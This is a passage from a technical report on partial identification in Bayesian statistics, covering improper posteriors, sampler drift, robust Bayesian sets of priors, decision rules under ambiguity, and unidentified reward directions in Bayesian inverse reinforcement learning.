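The right-hand side has a finite integral over d as long as the person has picked each option at least once. But it does not depend on m, so its integral over all values of m is infinite. Therefore, none of m, r₁ and r₂ has a proper posterior, whatever the sample size.

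Cutting the prior off at some large bound A gives a proper posterior but not a useful one. With d = 1 established and a flat prior on r between −A and A, the mean of r₁ is 0.5 for every A, but the standard deviation of r₁ is (2A − 1)/√12, which is 5.5 for A = 10 and 577 for A = 1,000. If the prior is flat on eʳ instead, the mean is 9.5 for A = 10. Widening the range to assume less has therefore increased the disagreement between the two means from 0.5 against 0.66 to 0.5 against 9.5.

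In *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), Andrew Gelman and Ben Goodrich agree that no Bayesian inference is possible from an improper posterior. However, software may produce numbers anyway. In *Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models*, Gelfand and Sahu (1999) point out that nonidentifiability arises in the usual generalized linear models, a family that includes the logistic choice model and many standard regressions.

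### A sampler with nowhere to settle

Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. It generates a long chain of parameter values, each depending on the one before, whose frequencies approach the posterior. One simple version, the random-walk Metropolis algorithm, proposes a random step from (d, m) to (d′, m′) and accepts it with probability

min(1, L(d′)/L(d))

where L is the likelihood. Under the flat prior, acceptance depends only on d. The successive values of d therefore form a valid chain of their own, which converges to the proper posterior of d. But nothing pulls m back. If accepted steps change m by about 0.1 and are equally likely to go up or down, m will typically be 10 units from its starting point after 10,000 accepted steps and 100 units away after a million. The chain can report d correctly, along with any prediction that depends only on d, while its average for m depends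 on where it started and how long it ran.

The Stan manual demonstrates this with a model of two redundant intercepts, whose sum is identified. It fits the model to 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, using four chains each for flat priors and for normal priors with a standard deviation of 10. The statistic R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree.

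| | Flat priors | Normal priors |
|---|---|---|
| First intercept, middle 90% of draws | −2,300 to 6,000 | −12 to 12 |
| R̂ for the first intercept | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the sum | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R̂ for the sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The chains with flat priors moved thousands of units apart along the ridge but still gave consistent estimates of the sum. A model with a single intercept gave almost the same estimate, 0.17.

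Stan's algorithm takes long steps along a ridge, which makes the failure obvious. The failure can be harder to see with Gibbs sampling, an older method that updates one parameter at a time. Given a value for the second intercept, the data determine the first to within about 0.1, so each full update moves the pair only about 0.14 along the ridge. After 1,000 updates, the intercepts have typically drifted by 4 or 5 units. If all the chains start near zero, their output could easily look like a rough estimate near zero.

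*Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, a tutorial from Aalto University, recommends always using proper priors, which give the chain a distribution to converge to. But with the normal priors in the table, the software reports a standard deviation of 7.1 for the first intercept, which matches the √50, or about 7.07, that the prior alone gives once the sum is known.

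## Inference without the part of the prior that data cannot check

An analyst who cannot defend any particular conditional prior can use a set of priors instead. Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set and reports the range of posteriors. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) adapts this method to partially identified models by keeping a single prior for φ and allowing every possible conditional prior.

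### One prior for φ and every prior for the rest

The analyst chooses a prior for φ and computes its posterior in the usual way. The set of priors contains every joint prior that combines this prior for φ with a conditional prior for θ given φ that is confined to the identified set. The conditional prior may be flat, lopsided or concentrated on a single point, and it may vary arbitrarily with φ. Updating each joint prior gives a set of posteriors for θ.

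Nobody can work through infinitely many priors one at a time, but Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the posterior of φ is enough to find the extremes. Suppose we want the lowest posterior probability that any prior in the set gives to the claim that θ lies in T. For each φ, the least favourable conditional prior puts all its probability outside T if the identified set has any values there. It cannot do so if the whole identified set lies inside T. Hence

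lowest P(θ ∈ T | data) = P(the identified set lies inside T | data)

highest P(θ ∈ T | data) = P(the identified set overlaps T | data)

Posterior means work in a similar way. If the identified set runs from ℓ(φ) to u(φ), the lowest mean comes from the conditional prior that always places θ at the lower end, and the highest from the one that always places it at the upper end. The range of posterior means is

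[E(ℓ(φ) | data), E(u(φ) | data)]

and every value in between is the mean under some prior in the set.

A 90% robust credible region has at least 90% posterior probability under every prior in the set. By the formula for the lowest probability, it must contain the whole identified set with posterior probability at least 90%. Giacomini and Kitagawa take the shortest such interval. For each possible centre, they measure the distance to the farther end of the identified set in every posterior draw of φ and take the 90th percentile of these distances. The interval is centred where this percentile is smallest, and its radius is that smallest value.

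In the interval model with 500 observations, φ̂ = 0 and λ = 1, the two kinds of report look like this:

| | Uniform conditional prior | Every conditional prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of θ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 90% region | [0.047, 0.953] | [−0.074, 1.074] |
| Probability that θ is positive | 98% | 50% to 100% |
| Probability that θ exceeds 0.5 | 50% | 0 to 100% |

The 50% in the third row comes from the prior that sets θ equal to φ, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The range from 0 to 1 shows that the data do not favour the middle of the interval, though a reader who sees only the mean of 0.5 might think they do.

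Earlier methods also produced the region [−0.074, 1.074], as a 90% credible set for the identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa's result implies that any reader who accepts the model and the prior for φ must also assign a posterior probability of at least 90% to θ lying in this region, whatever conditional prior they hold.

### Convergence and coverage

As the sample grows, the range of posterior means converges to the true identified set if that set is an interval. Giacomini and Kitagawa's proof requires the true set to be bounded and to vary continuously with φ near φ₀. The posterior of φ must concentrate at φ₀, and the prior for φ must not put positive probability on any single point. The endpoints of the identified set must also meet a condition slightly stronger than having a finite posterior mean, and a finite posterior variance is enough.

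If the identified set has gaps, the range of posterior means converges to the smallest interval that contains the set. In the earlier example, where the observations are normal with mean |a|, suppose the data show that |a| = 2. Then a must be −2 or 2, but the range of posterior means runs from −2 to 2. It includes zero, which a cannot equal, because someone who gives the two values equal probability has a posterior mean of zero.

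Giacomini and Kitagawa also prove that, in the limit of large samples, their 90% region contains the true identified set in 90% of repeated samples. For a one-dimensional target, this result requires two further conditions. First, the posterior of φ around φ̂ and the sampling distribution of φ̂ around φ₀ must approach the same normal distribution. Second, the ends of the identified set must be smooth functions of φ with nonzero slopes at φ₀, which rules out an end that has a kink or is flat there. Like Kline and Tamer's result, the guarantee holds for each true φ separately.

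In the interval model, both ends of the identified set move one for one with φ, so the conditions hold and coverage of the set is 90% at every sample size. Coverage of θ is at least 95%, even if θ lies at one end of the set.

### How much a conclusion owes to the conditional prior

Someone who has a credible conditional prior can still compute the robust results and compare. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting both, and measure the contribution of the prior by

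1 − (width of the single-prior credible region) / (width of the robust credible region)

with the same probability for both regions. In the interval example this is 1 − 0.906/1.147, or 21%.

They apply the comparison to the effect of American monetary policy on output, using quarterly data from 1965 to 2006. Their vector autoregression contains the federal funds rate, output, inflation and real money balances, and their single prior is the Haar prior. Under the sign restrictions, an unexpected tightening does not raise inflation or money balances, or lower the interest rate, in the same quarter or the next. Two further restrictions set the immediate and long-run effects on output to zero. The table gives the response of output after ten quarters, in per cent, to a tightening of one standard deviation.

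| | No restrictions | Signs only | Signs and both zero effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prior mean | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| Single-prior 90% region | [−0.65, 0.27] | [−0.43, 0.14] | [−0.40, −0.01] |
| Range of posterior means | [−0.68, 0.51] | [−0.42, 0.25] | [−0.29, −0.08] |
| Robust 90% region | [−0.88, 0.76] | [−0.62, 0.47] | [−0.50, 0.13] |
| Lowest probability of a fall in output | 0% | 1% | 75% |
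| Contribution of the prior | 44% | 48% | 38% |

With the sign restrictions alone, the Haar prior gives a negative mean, but under another conditional prior the probability of a fall could be as low as 1%. The range of means includes zero, so if the estimates of φ are about right, more data of the same kind would not determine the sign.

With all the restrictions, the single-prior region excludes zero but the robust region includes it, so an economist who reported only the single-prior region would claim more than the restrictions and the data support. Every conditional prior gives a negative mean, and the robust region extends above zero because φ is still uncertain. More data could therefore determine the sign, provided the restrictions are true. The restrictions are compatible with 97% of the posterior draws of φ, which is only weak support for them.

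The prior's contribution hardly distinguishes these cases. It drops only from 48% to 38%, although the lowest probability of a fall in output rises from 1% to 75%. The contribution also depends on the chosen probability level. In the interval model with unlimited data and a uniform conditional prior, it is 10% for 90% regions and 50% for 50% regions. It is therefore best read together with the range of means. Across the eight sets of restrictions and three horizons in Giacomini and Kitagawa's study, the contribution ranges from 11% to 52%, and every robust region includes zero.

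An analyst may have to assume a lot to reach conclusions that hardly depend on the conditional prior. Read and Zhu's oil-market model reaches such conclusions, but it restricts the signs of the immediate effects, caps the response of oil production to price at 0.0258, and specifies the sign of the supply shock in eight particular months. Such tight restrictions also slow computation. An ordinary single-prior analysis took about 90 hours with the standard sampler and 3 hours with Read and Zhu's. A robust analysis requires even more computation because it needs the ends of the identified set for every draw of φ.

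### When the range is the whole line

Suppose a long record of choices between two options has established that d = r₁ − r₂ = 1. If the payoffs r₁ and r₂ can be any real numbers, every value of r₁ fits the record when r₂ = r₁ − 1, so the identified set for r₁ is the whole real line. The posterior mean of r₁ can then take any value, depending on the prior, and no bounded interval is a robust credible region.

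If both payoffs must lie between −1 and 1, r₁ can only be between 0 and 1, and the range of its posterior means is [0, 1]. The two flat priors from the earlier example, with means of 0.5 and 0.66, both fall inside. This range depends on the bounds, and would be [−9, 10] if the payoffs could lie between −10 and 10. Allowing every conditional prior removes assumptions about the shape of the distribution but not about which values are possible, so the analyst still has to defend the bounds.

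Separate ranges also do not show how the payoffs are related. The range for r₂ is [−1, 0], so both ranges include zero, although the payoffs cannot be equal. An analyst comparing the options should compute the range of r₁ − r₂ directly, which contains only the value 1.

### Priors near a reference prior

People often know something about the unidentified direction, and allowing every conditional prior discards that knowledge. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) makes this objection with a labour-market example. Earlier studies mostly put the elasticity of labour supply between 0.1 and 2.2. That evidence does not justify one exact prior, but it does make a prior spread over the plausible range more credible than one concentrated on an extreme value. *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"* (Bonhomme, 2019) adds that economists often introduce prior information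 because the data alone are not informative enough, so they may learn little from a worst case over a large set of priors.

Giacomini and Kitagawa do not regard a wide range as a defect, since it can prompt researchers to look for better restrictions or further evidence. That is a fair answer for someone who has no such evidence yet. For someone who does, Giacomini and colleagues propose a middle course. The analyst chooses a reference conditional prior p* and allows only priors p that are close to it, in the sense that

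∫ p(θ | φ) ln[p(θ | φ) / p*(θ | φ)] dθ ≤ R

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two priors are the same and grows as they differ more. The prior for φ stays fixed, so all the priors in the set fit the data equally well. The priors with the highest and lowest means have densities proportional to p* multiplied by e^(tθ) and e^(−tθ) respectively, where t is as large as the limit R allows and can differ between the two.

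The ranges below are for a target between 0 and 1, with a uniform reference prior and unlimited data. They apply both to the interval model with φ = 0 and λ = 1 and to r₁ in the bounded choice with d = 1.

| R | Range of posterior means |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 |

R is hard to interpret by itself. Giacomini and colleagues suggest computing the range of prior means that R implies for some familiar quantity, and adjusting R until that range matches what the analyst believes. In this example, someone who is confident only that the mean lies between about 0.37 and 0.63 would choose R = 0.1.

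A limit on R also gives finite answers when the payoffs are unbounded. With independent standard normal priors on the payoffs, r₁ given d = 1 is N(0.5, 0.5). For a normal reference prior with standard deviation σ, the mean can move by at most σ√(2R), which here is √R, so R = 1 allows means of r₁ from −0.5 to 1.5. The range also depends on p*, and would be ten times as wide if the reference prior had ten times the standard deviation.

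Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, restrict the set another way, by averaging a model that has a single prior with one that allows every conditional prior. In the interval model, giving half the weight to the assumption that θ is at the midpoint narrows the range of means from [0, 1] to [0.25, 0.75]. If the two models predict the same data and share a prior for φ, the data never change that weight. In a monetary application, they find that concluding that a tightening lowers output requires a probability above 0.05 for the assumption that prices do not react immediately to a policy shock. Readers can compare that threshold with their own confidence in the assumption.

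Liao (2024), in *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models*, fixes beliefs about only one feature of a model. For example, in a trial with imperfect compliance, researchers usually assume that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned to do. With Liao's method, the analyst instead specifies a distribution for the share of people who do the opposite, given the distribution of the data, and allows all priors consistent with that distribution. This suits someone who can say how badly an assumption might fail but has no view on the rest of the model.

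### Choosing an action

With a set of priors, each action has a range of expected losses, and the worst-case rule is to choose the action whose largest expected loss is smallest.

Suppose unlimited data show that the net benefit θ of a policy lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and that rejecting the policy yields zero. A Bayesian with a uniform conditional prior expects a benefit of 0.3 and approves. The worst-case rule rejects, because the set of priors includes one that puts θ at −0.2. A third rule minimizes the worst regret, which is the gap between the result of an action and the best result available for the same θ. Regret is at most 0.2 for approval and 0.8 for rejection, so this rule approves. All three rules would agree if the whole identified set lay on one side of zero. When zero is inside the identified set, a Bayesian's choice depends on the conditional prior, and a Bayesian who expected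 θ to be near −0.2 would reject.

Under squared-error loss, the Bayesian estimate is the posterior mean. Giacomini and colleagues show that as R and then the sample size go to infinity, the worst-case estimate tends to the midpoint of the identified set, if the reference prior covers that set. A uniform conditional prior gives the same estimate, which they offer as a new justification for using that prior as a reference. The justification depends on the scale used to measure error. If r₁ lies between 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5. But e^r₁ then lies between 1 and e, and the midpoint of that interval corresponds to r₁ of about 0.62. The choice of scale is now part of the loss function, where the decision-maker can at least defend it by saying which errors are serious.

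*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) applies all three rules to a central bank that chooses a path for interest rates to keep output and inflation near their targets. If the bank acts through unexpected changes in the rate, its loss depends only on the column of the matrix Q for the policy shock, and not on that column's sign. A decision can therefore require less identification than a full account of the economy does.

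Their numerical comparisons test the Bayes rule against the common practice of treating point estimates as the true values. In simulations, the Bayes rule had the lower expected loss at 95.1% to 99.9% of the parameter values they drew from the posterior. For the United States at the start of 2006, the rule's recommendation was to raise rates and then partly reverse the rise, whether the bank surprised the public or announced its path in advance. The recommendation based on point estimates differed between the two cases. These results are good evidence for taking uncertainty into account, but they do not show whether a central bank should use one prior or guard against the worst case.

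### The worst case before or after the data

A decision-maker who prefers the worst-case rule can apply it before or after seeing the data. Applying it before means choosing a plan, with an action for every possible result, that minimizes the worst expected loss over the set of priors. Applying it after means updating every prior and then choosing the action that minimizes the worst posterior expected loss. The two approaches give the same actions when there is only one prior, but they can differ when there are several, because the worst prior may depend on the result.

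*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which they do. A policy's effect in a study population, φ, is either −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect at home, θ, is within 1 of φ. The study indicates the right value of φ with, say, 75% probability. The policymaker allows every prior for θ given φ that makes the overall mean of θ zero. So if θ has mean t when φ = 2, with t anywhere from 1 to 3, it has mean −t when φ = −2. The posterior mean of θ is then 0.75t − 0.25t = 0.5t after a favourable result and −0.5t after an unfavourable one.

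Suppose the policymaker must approve or reject the policy regardless of what the study finds. Rejection yields zero. Before the data arrive, approval also yields zero on average under every prior in the set, and Lim breaks the tie in favour of approval. If the policymaker instead evaluates approval after each result, the worst mean is −1.5 after an unfavourable result and 0.5 after a favourable one. These average to −0.5, so the policymaker rejects. But the −1.5 requires t = 3 and the 0.5 requires t = 1, and no prior in the set has both values of t.

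The conflict does not depend on the tie. If approval also brought a certain benefit of 0.1, a Bayesian with any prior in the set would approve, but the worst-case value after each result would be −0.4, which still favours rejection. A more accurate study widens the gap between the two evaluations, which is 2p − 1. However, the conflict in this example arises only if the policymaker cannot act on the result. A policymaker who could act on it would approve after a favourable result and reject after an unfavourable one, and both worst-case rules would agree.

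Lim proves that evaluating the worst case after the data preserves the original set of beliefs about θ exactly when the set is built by choosing conditional priors separately for each φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full set meets this condition, and so do the neighbourhoods of Giacomini and colleagues, which limit the divergence at each φ separately. The set defined by requiring θ to average zero does not, because that requirement ties beliefs at φ = 2 to beliefs at φ = −2. Lim therefore recommends evaluating the worst case after the data only for sets that meet the condition, and treats the plan made before the data as the benchmark. But once the data arrive, an action in that plan can fail to minimize the worst expected loss, so the policymaker may be unwilling to take it.

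## Which parts of a reward demonstrations leave to the prior

The single choice between options worth r₁ and r₂ had no effect on later decisions, but in most behaviour each action brings a reward now and also changes what is possible next. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such behaviour to infer the reward function that a person or program pursues. The Bayesian version gives a reward posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the observed behaviour. Single choices left one coordinate unidentified, the average of r₁ and r₂, whereas sequential choices leave one unidentified coordinate for every state the demonstrator can be in.

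### The demonstration likelihood

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, such as the rooms of a building, and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with some transition probability. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount, but not the rewards.

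The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

where the expectation is over the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Because γ is less than 1, every reward function has exactly one solution Q.

To learn from demonstrations, one also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did not want to assume an infallible expert, so they made better actions more likely instead of certain. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Written out in full, it is

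P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to choose the best action. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of these choice probabilities over all observed decisions, multiplied by the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on the reward, so they cancel from the posterior (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). With two actions, the formula is the logistic choice rule from the earlier example, where β times the difference in action values replaces d.

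Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as a constant Z and drop it in a proof about their sampling algorithm, although it depends on R. Without it, adding 1 to every reward would multiply the likelihood of each decision by e^(β/(1 − γ)), even though no choice would change. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the denominator out as a sum, as do Bajgar and colleagues. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same kind of likelihood and treats the action values as jointly Gaussian.

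Economists have long used a similar model, called dynamic discrete choice, to study how workers choose between job offers or when a bus company replaces an engine. The decision-maker always takes the best action, but each action's value includes a random shock that the economist does not see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shocks follow the standard extreme-value distribution, dynamic discrete choice gives the same behaviour as a common variant of inverse reinforcement learning. In that variant, a "soft" Q replaces Q, and (1/β) ln Σ_b e^(βQ(s′, b)) replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The two kinds of Q generally predict different behaviour from the same reward, but they leave the same directions unidentified.

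### Shaping changes the reward but not the behaviour

Choose any function Φ of the state and define a new reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. When these additions are discounted and summed along a route, the terms for later states cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The demonstrator's actions cannot change this term, so it gives the demonstrator no reason to act differently.

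The proof for the likelihood takes two steps. First, try Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as the solution of the Bellman equation for R′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it comes out of the maximum, and the right-hand side becomes

R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ] − γ E[Φ(s′)]

The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel. What remains is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the guess satisfies the equation, and it is the only solution. Second, put Q′ into the choice probability:

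e^(βQ(s, a) − βΦ(s)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b) − βΦ(s)) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(s, b))

The factor e^(−βΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Every observed decision, and therefore a record of any length, has the same probability under R and R′. Kang gives the corresponding proof for soft Q, which works because lowering every action value in s′ by Φ(s′) lowers the soft maximum by the same amount.

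Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. In general, Φ can take a different value in each state, so the rewards with equal likelihood form a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same flatness in an estimation method that uses no prior.

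### The converse, and states never visited

If the demonstrator visits every state, shaping is the only ambiguity. To see this, suppose that R and R′ give the same choice probabilities in every state. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions a and b is e^(β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))), so the differences between action values must also agree. That means Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a) is the same for every action in s, and we can call it −Φ(s). Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives

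R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q′(s′, b) ] = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

so R′ is a shaped version of R.

Kang credits the converse to two papers from different fields. The first, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002), studies a decision-maker observed over two periods. The economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future value of one reference action. The choice probabilities then determine all the other current payoffs exactly. Any other assumptions about the fixed quantities would fit the same data equally well but give different payoffs.

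The second is *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which gives a formula for every reward that fits. In the notation used here, with π(a | s) for the choice probabilities and V(s) for the soft value of being in state s, it is

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

For any function V, exactly one reward function produces the demonstrated behaviour and has V as its value function. The reward function can therefore be described by the choice probabilities, which are the identified parameter φ, and the values V(s), which are the unidentified coordinates η. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk entries. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so there are n(k − 1) free choice probabilities, which leaves n dimensions unidentified. That is half of the reward function's dimensions with two actions and a tenth with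 ten.

Identifiability results for Ramachandran and Amir's own model, which uses the ordinary Q, came later. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had covered strictly optimal demonstrators and those described by soft Q, but not this model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) analysed it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and found that both softmax models leave the same ambiguity in the reward.

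The rewards in states that the demonstrator never visits are also unidentified. A demonstrator who follows the exponential rule has some chance of taking any action, so unlimited demonstrations cover every state that can be reached from the starting point, but they contain no information about the rewards in other states. If the prior makes the rewards in an unreachable state independent of the rest, their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. Limited demonstrations also provide little information about the rewards in a state that is merely hard to reach. For example, if β is 5 and the only way into the state is an action worth 2 less than the alternative, the demonstrator takes that action about once in 22,000 decisions.

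Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend these results in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infinite sets of states and actions, for demonstrators described by soft Q. They also prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the same changes in the weights leave behaviour unaffected whatever the true weights are. An analyst who knows the environment can therefore work out which directions are unidentified before collecting any demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how strongly behaviour responds to a change in the weights. The learner needs more demonstrations when the response is weaker, and no number of them is enough when there is no response.

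### Two states and four rewards

A small example shows how much of the prior the demonstrations leave unchanged. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the demonstrator in the same state, and "move" leads to the other one. The discount factor is 0.5, and the learner knows β. Under the prior, the four rewards are independent, each with distribution N(0, σ²).

Two of the four dimensions are unidentified, one for each state. The second column below shows how shaping changes each reward for any Φ(1) and Φ(2), and the next two columns use particular values.

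| Reward | Change for any Φ | Φ(1) = Φ(2) = −1 | Φ(1) = 1, Φ(2) = −1 | Prior variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(1, stay) | −0.5Φ(1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 30% |
| R(1, move) | 0.5Φ(2) − Φ(1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 70% |
| R(2, stay) | −0.5Φ(2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| R(2, move) | 0.5Φ(1) − Φ(2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 70% |

The two choices give two directions in the four-dimensional space of rewards. These directions are perpendicular, since the dot product of their columns is zero, and every other shaping is a linear combination of them. Their squared lengths are 1 and 5.

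Four independent normal rewards with equal variance have the same variance σ² along every direction, and their components along perpendicular directions are independent. Unlimited demonstrations fix the position of the reward along the two remaining perpendicular directions. By the updating rule, the components along the two shaping directions then keep their prior distributions. To find how much variance a single reward keeps, square its entry in each of the two columns, divide by the squared length of that column, and add:

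stay: 0.5²/1 + 0.5²/5 = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

move: 0.5²/1 + 1.5²/5 = 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70

With unlimited data, the variance of each stay reward is 0.3σ² and that of each move reward is 0.7σ². These figures are the same for any known, positive β.

What the demonstrations do establish are two combinations of rewards:

R(1, stay) + R(2, stay) − R(1, move) − R(2, move)

3[R(1, stay) − R(2, stay)] − [R(1, move) − R(2, move)]

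The first measures how much better staying is than moving across both states together. The second is harder to describe because it mixes immediate rewards with the value of being in one state or the other. No combination of the two isolates any of the four rewards.

The example allows rewards to depend on the action. Ramachandran and Amir let them depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting. Under that restriction, demonstrations in this environment would determine both rewards up to a common constant. But the restriction assumes that the demonstrator never prefers one action to another for its own sake, and the learner needs to know whether that is true when it faces the new environment described next.

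### A confident mistake in a new environment

The ambiguity doesn't matter if the learner only has to act in the environment where it watched the demonstrator, because all the rewards that fit have the same optimal actions there. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. But Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning rewards instead of copying actions partly because a reward lets the learner compute a new policy when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues give the same reason for wanting the actual reward rather than just one that fits.

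Suppose the door between the two states closes, so that both actions in state 1 now lead back to state 1. An agent in state 1 should then choose whichever action has the higher immediate reward. All that matters is the difference

R(1, stay) − R(1, move)

The difference between the two rewards has prior variance 2σ². The first shaping direction changes both rewards by 0.5, so it does not change the difference. The second changes the difference by −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1, so the variance that remains after unlimited demonstrations is (1²/5)σ², or 0.2σ².

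The demonstrations have removed 90% of the variance, but they don't fully determine the reward. Suppose σ = 1, β = 1, and the demonstrator moves 73% of the time in each state over a very long record. Moving must then be worth 1 more than staying in both states. The first column of numbers gives the learner's posterior mean, and the second gives a different reward that produces exactly the same behaviour.

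| | Learner's posterior mean | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| R(1, stay) | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| R(1, move) | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| R(2, stay) | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| R(2, move) | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Q(1, move) − Q(1, stay) | 1 | 1 |
| Q(2, move) − Q(2, stay) | 1 | 1 |
| R(1, stay) − R(1, move) | −1 | 0.5 |

The demonstrator dislikes moving out of state 1 but does it to reach the large reward in state 2. The learner's best guess is that the demonstrator likes moving. While the door is open, the two explanations predict the same choices.

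With the door closed, they disagree. The learner's posterior for the difference is N(−1, 0.2), with a standard deviation of 0.447, so the probability that moving is better is

Ψ(1/0.447) = 98.7%

The learner therefore moves, although staying is better by 0.5 at every step. Over all future steps, it expects a discounted gain of 2 relative to staying but instead loses 1. A million more demonstrations with the door open would not change the 98.7%. Demonstrations with the door closed could change it, and the report discusses the use of further environments later.

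Such a true reward is very rare under the prior. Among rewards that produce this behaviour, the prior gives a 1.3% probability that staying is better by any amount. The actual difference of 0.5 lies 3.35 standard deviations above the posterior mean, and a difference at least that large has a probability of 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,500. If we draw many rewards from the prior and let a learner observe each demonstrator without limit, the learner picks the wrong action in the closed environment about 10% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, it is less than 98.7% sure of its choice. Its probabilities are right on average, as they always are when the true reward is drawn from the prior.

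Real rewards often will not look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Ramachandran and Amir observe that in many real problems most states have negligible rewards. Suppose every demonstrator in a group has just two nonzero rewards, 3 for moving out of state 2 and 0.1 for staying in state 1. They go to state 1 only in order to come back. A learner with the normal prior would credit part of the value of state 2 to the act of moving towards it. After unlimited demonstrations, it would be 96% sure that moving is better in the closed environment, and it would be wrong about every member of the group. A prior that expected few nonzero rewards would do better here, but the demonstrations cannot show which prior is right.

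The size of the problem depends on how much the demonstrator cares about the future. For a general discount, the surviving variance of the difference is

σ²γ²/(1 + γ²)

This is zero when γ = 0, because a demonstrator who ignores the future chooses by immediate reward alone. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.45σ², more than twice its value at γ = 0.5. Magnac and Thesmar draw the same contrast in econometrics. An economist can infer the differences between payoffs from choices alone in a static model, but in a dynamic model must also know the future value of the reference action.

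The example also understates the ambiguity, because its rewards depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state as well, which creates a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a good room or a bad room with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the good room and −10 for the bad one has the same expected value as no reward for either, so both reward functions lead to the same demonstrations. If the probability of the good room is 90% in a new environment, the expected reward is 8 under the first function and still 0 under the second.

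Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new one. They conclude that demonstrations in a single environment cannot guarantee transfer to another when rewards depend on the next state. The theorem establishes that such rewards exist, but not how likely they are. A Bayesian with a prior over next-state rewards would still get a definite posterior in the new environment, but the conditional prior would determine much of it.

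### Demonstrators who never err

The demonstrator considered so far sometimes makes mistakes, and how often they take the worse action reveals how much worse it is. A strictly optimal demonstrator always takes the best action, which reveals the ranking of the actions but not how much their rewards differ.

The likelihood is then one if every observed action is optimal under R, and zero otherwise. (Ties between actions have probability zero under a continuous prior.) Once the demonstrator has visited every state, the posterior is the prior restricted to the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, rescaled to have total probability one. More visits don't change the posterior, because the demonstrator will only repeat the same actions.

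Choi and Kim call the remaining set of rewards the reward optimality region and, building on work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, describe it with linear inequalities. In the two-state example, suppose that the demonstrator always moves. If that is optimal, the value of state 1 is [4R(1, move) + 2R(2, move)]/3. Staying for one step must not be better, and the same must hold in state 2, which gives

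R(1, stay) ≤ [2R(1, move) + R(2, move)]/3

R(2, stay) ≤ [2R(2, move) + R(1, move)]/3

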